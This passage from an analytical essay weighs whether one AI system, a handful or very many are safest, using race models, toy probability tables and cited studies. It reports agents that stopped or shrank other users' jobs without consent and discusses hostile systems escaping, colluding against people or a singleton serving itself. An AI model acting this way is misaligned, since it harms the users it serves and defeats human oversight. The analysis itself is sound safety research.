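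These are mistakes on tests, which may be poor evidence about aims. Two models could make the same mistakes in mathematics even if only one of them was loyal to its users. But developers also use similar methods to shape their models' aims, so five systems from five companies probably provide less protection, perhaps much less, than five independent systems would.

### The case for a single system

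Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world with one decision-making body at the top. That body could be a world government or an AI system, as long as it can prevent any threat to its supremacy. It would have no rivals to fight or race against, and it could enforce agreements that separate powers would break.

With a single system, people would take the greatest risk only once if the system were aligned. Suppose a single system has a 60 percent chance of being aligned and, if it is, keeps everyone safe afterwards. Suppose also that several systems would keep people safe at first but have a 2 percent chance per year of starting a catastrophic war. People would be more likely to survive the first 25 years with several systems, but more likely to survive any longer period with one. The comparison depends on whether the yearly risk ever falls, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a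 high enough risk of lasting conflict could make a single system safer.

A developer without rivals can also be careful without falling behind. In 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, in which each team could skimp on safety to go faster. They found that more teams and more hostility between teams can raise the risk of disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill for winning. The risk also grew when the teams knew more about one another's capabilities.

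*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose either careful development or a faster, riskier path. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. If either takes the faster path, both suffer a shared loss, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI.

Suppose finishing first is worth 100 units more than finishing second, and a country that hurries while its rival is careful finishes first 75 percent of the time. Hurrying then raises its chance from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth 25 units. If the shared harm from hurrying is less than 25 units, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both hurry although they would be better off if both were careful. If the shared harm is more than 25 units, neither country wants to hurry as long as it trusts the other to be careful. But a country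 that expects its rival to hurry will suffer the shared harm anyway, so it has reason to hurry too.

The model has only two countries, but we can add more. Suppose the shared cost is 40 units and a hasty racer is three times as likely to finish first as a careful one. With two racers, each should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a 63 percent chance that the other will be. The required chance for each of the others rises to about 79 percent with three racers, 85 percent with five, and 92 percent with twenty. Each racer needs more confidence in every other because a single hasty one is enough to impose the cost on everyone. The prize doesn't become more tempting as the number grows, since each racer has a smaller chance of winning it.

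Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them develops AGI. The countries can stay cautious more easily if careful development brings better returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. As AGI approaches, they have less to gain from future cooperation and are more tempted to hurry.

The hope of creating a singleton can make the race worse. In the example with two countries and a shared cost of 40 units, careful development is possible because a country gains only 25 units by hurrying. If the winner could rule the world, finishing first might be worth 200 units more than finishing second. A country would then gain 50 units by hurrying, and both would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. A single system therefore avoids the dangers of a race only if the developers merge their projects or agree to stop competing before the race is over.

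Some direct evidence suggests that one system can also manage shared resources better than several. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent that served every user, called a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models.

In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a limited budget for running AI jobs overnight, and some jobs mattered more than others. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, compared with 30 percent for teams whose agents could message one another and 7 percent for teams whose agents could not.

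Larger teams were less active. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without the users' consent about 4 to 7 times per run. Runs in which this happened usually had better overall results, so good overall results didn't mean that every agent had respected the other users.

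The gap was smaller when users shared a queue for changes to a software project. The two Claude models' teams achieved about 80 percent of the best possible result there, and their coordinators just over 90 percent. In a third setting, agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. When information about each patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol's coordinator succeeded in about 93 percent of cases and its teams in 57 percent.

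Several systems might still get many of the benefits of a single one if they agreed on rules or accepted a common referee. In the budget setting, Paliskara and colleagues gave the Claude teams a leader with no jobs of its own. When they told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams from about 71 to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for the coordinator.

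The researchers also asked the coordinator to serve everyone, an advantage that a single powerful AI system might lack. The experiments therefore left out the main danger of a singleton, which is that it might serve only itself or its owner. Nobody outside it would be strong enough to correct it. Even an aligned system might later change its aims, and a government or company that controlled it might use it against everyone else. Among states, the United States intervened abroad more often once it had no equal in power.

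The technologist Ramez Naam, in *two ai futures to choose from*, also argues from history. He says that plural societies have done the most for freedom and well-being, while concentrated power caused some of the last century's greatest catastrophes. He places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is too dangerous for a plural world, because he says fears of runaway AI rest largely on thought experiments. This is a fair warning about human rulers, but history has no example of many superhuman AI systems sharing power either.

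With a singleton, people would also have no second chance if their first attempt failed, because a flawed system would already be too powerful to replace. Suppose the first advanced system has a 30 percent chance of being aligned. If people can contain a flawed system and learn from it, the second might have a 50 percent chance and the third a 70 percent chance. The chance of getting an aligned system within three attempts would then be about 90 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Even if one flawed system in five escaped and ended the process, the chance would be about 74 percent, compared with 30 percent for a singleton.

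### The case for very many

In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues for giving as many people as possible access to powerful AI. He thinks this would let people who run computer systems make them more secure, and he wants the people who work on AI to use one another's models to check for faults. He also says competition would prevent a monopoly. Language models don't tie users to one supplier as operating systems do, so users can switch if a company abuses its position.

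He considers several competing companies with closed models much better than a single laboratory, and open-weight models better still. A handful of companies would therefore achieve part of what he argues for. He accepts that widely available AI will cause accidents and that some people will misuse it, but compares it with earlier technologies such as the printing press, which caused harm but improved people's lives overall.

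Naam says he would change his mind if "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". His crucial disagreement with those who prefer tight control is over whether a model could pose such a risk. If one could, a single hostile system or malicious user might destroy everyone, so each additional holder of the technology would add to the danger.

The risk of misuse may depend heavily on how many people have access to advanced AI. Suppose that one person in ten million would use AI to try to cause a pandemic in a given year, and that each attempt would have a 1 percent chance of success. If 1,000 people had access to the necessary model, the yearly chance of such a pandemic would be about one in a million. If a billion people had access, there would be about 100 attempts a year and a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeded.

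Wider access would also help defenders, for example by speeding up vaccine development. But to lower the yearly chance to 1 percent, they would have to cut each attempt's chance of success from one in a hundred to about one in 10,000. That seems more plausible for software, which defenders can repair everywhere within days, than for hospitals and vaccine factories, which take much longer to expand.

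Safety agreements also become harder to keep as the number of parties grows. If each party has an independent 95 percent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 77 percent with five parties but only 36 percent with twenty. The same difficulty would hinder a plot among the systems against people.

Competition could gradually favour systems that do nothing for people. Suppose aligned systems start with 90 percent of resources, but spend half of their gains on people and so grow by only 5 percent each period. Hostile systems spend nothing on people and grow by 10 percent. After 48 periods, the aligned systems would hold less than half the resources. They could avoid this by restricting the hostile systems' growth or by agreeing that every system must contribute equally, but it would be hard to hold a million systems to such an agreement.

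Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* examines a similar question about people. It models how many people should hold power after AI transforms the economy, if the aim is to reach a nearly ideal future. The model includes rare "bodhisattvas", who are strongly committed to doing the most good and have arrived at the right values. It can also include rare "destroyers", who would ruin the future if they could.

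If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, a group of five has a 0.05 percent chance of including one, while a group of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance. If one person in a million is a destroyer, a group of 10,000 has a 1 percent chance of including one, while a group of a million has a 63 percent chance. Forethought puts the best range at about 10,000 to a million people. But if a destroyer can act alone, adding people beyond about 10,000 does more harm than good.

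The rates are guesses, and Forethought warns that the result is very sensitive to them. The model also assumes that the people in power are as different as randomly chosen people alive today, but AI systems with similar training might be much more alike. Still, the model suggests that going from one ruler to five would do little to bring in rare but valuable aims. Other benefits appear with far fewer powerholders. Forethought thinks most of the benefit of having equals who can challenge a ruler's views would come from going from one powerholder to somewhere between ten and a hundred.

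### When would a handful be best?

A small group of systems might have some of the advantages of both one system and many. If one system turned out to be hostile, the others could contain it, so people might get a second chance. If the systems were close to equal in strength, coming second in a race would do less harm, because the winner couldn't dominate the rest. And five systems could check one another's compliance with a safety agreement far more easily than a million could.

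But three to five systems could also have the disadvantages of both one system and very many. Five might be too few to make it likely that one was aligned, yet enough to fight one another or to include one that was hostile. A small group can also collude more easily than a large one.

A simple model shows when a handful of systems is safer than one or very many. Suppose people are safe if more than half of the systems are aligned and no system causes a catastrophe that the others can't stop. Each system has a 70 percent chance of being aligned and a separate chance of causing an unstoppable catastrophe, perhaps because someone misuses it. The table gives the chance that people are safe.

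| Systems | 0.5% chance of unstoppable catastrophe per system | 2% chance per system | 10% chance per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 69% | 63% |
| 3 | 77% | 74% | 57% |
| 5 | 82% | 76% | 49% |
| 20 | 86% | 64% | 12% |

Five systems do better than either one or twenty only if each system's chance of causing an unstoppable catastrophe is between about 0.9 and 4.4 percent. Below that range twenty do best, and above it one does. Changing the other assumptions would move the range, but five would still do best only if the risk were too high for twenty and low enough to justify having more than one.

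The table also assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If the systems shared all their flaws, they would be aligned or hostile together, and the chance that most were aligned would stay at 70 percent however many there were. Each extra system would add another chance of an unstoppable catastrophe without making the group more trustworthy, so one system would be safest in every column. The case for three to five therefore depends on the systems differing in ways that affect their aims. The evidence on shared mistakes is a reason to doubt that separate companies will produce such differences by default.
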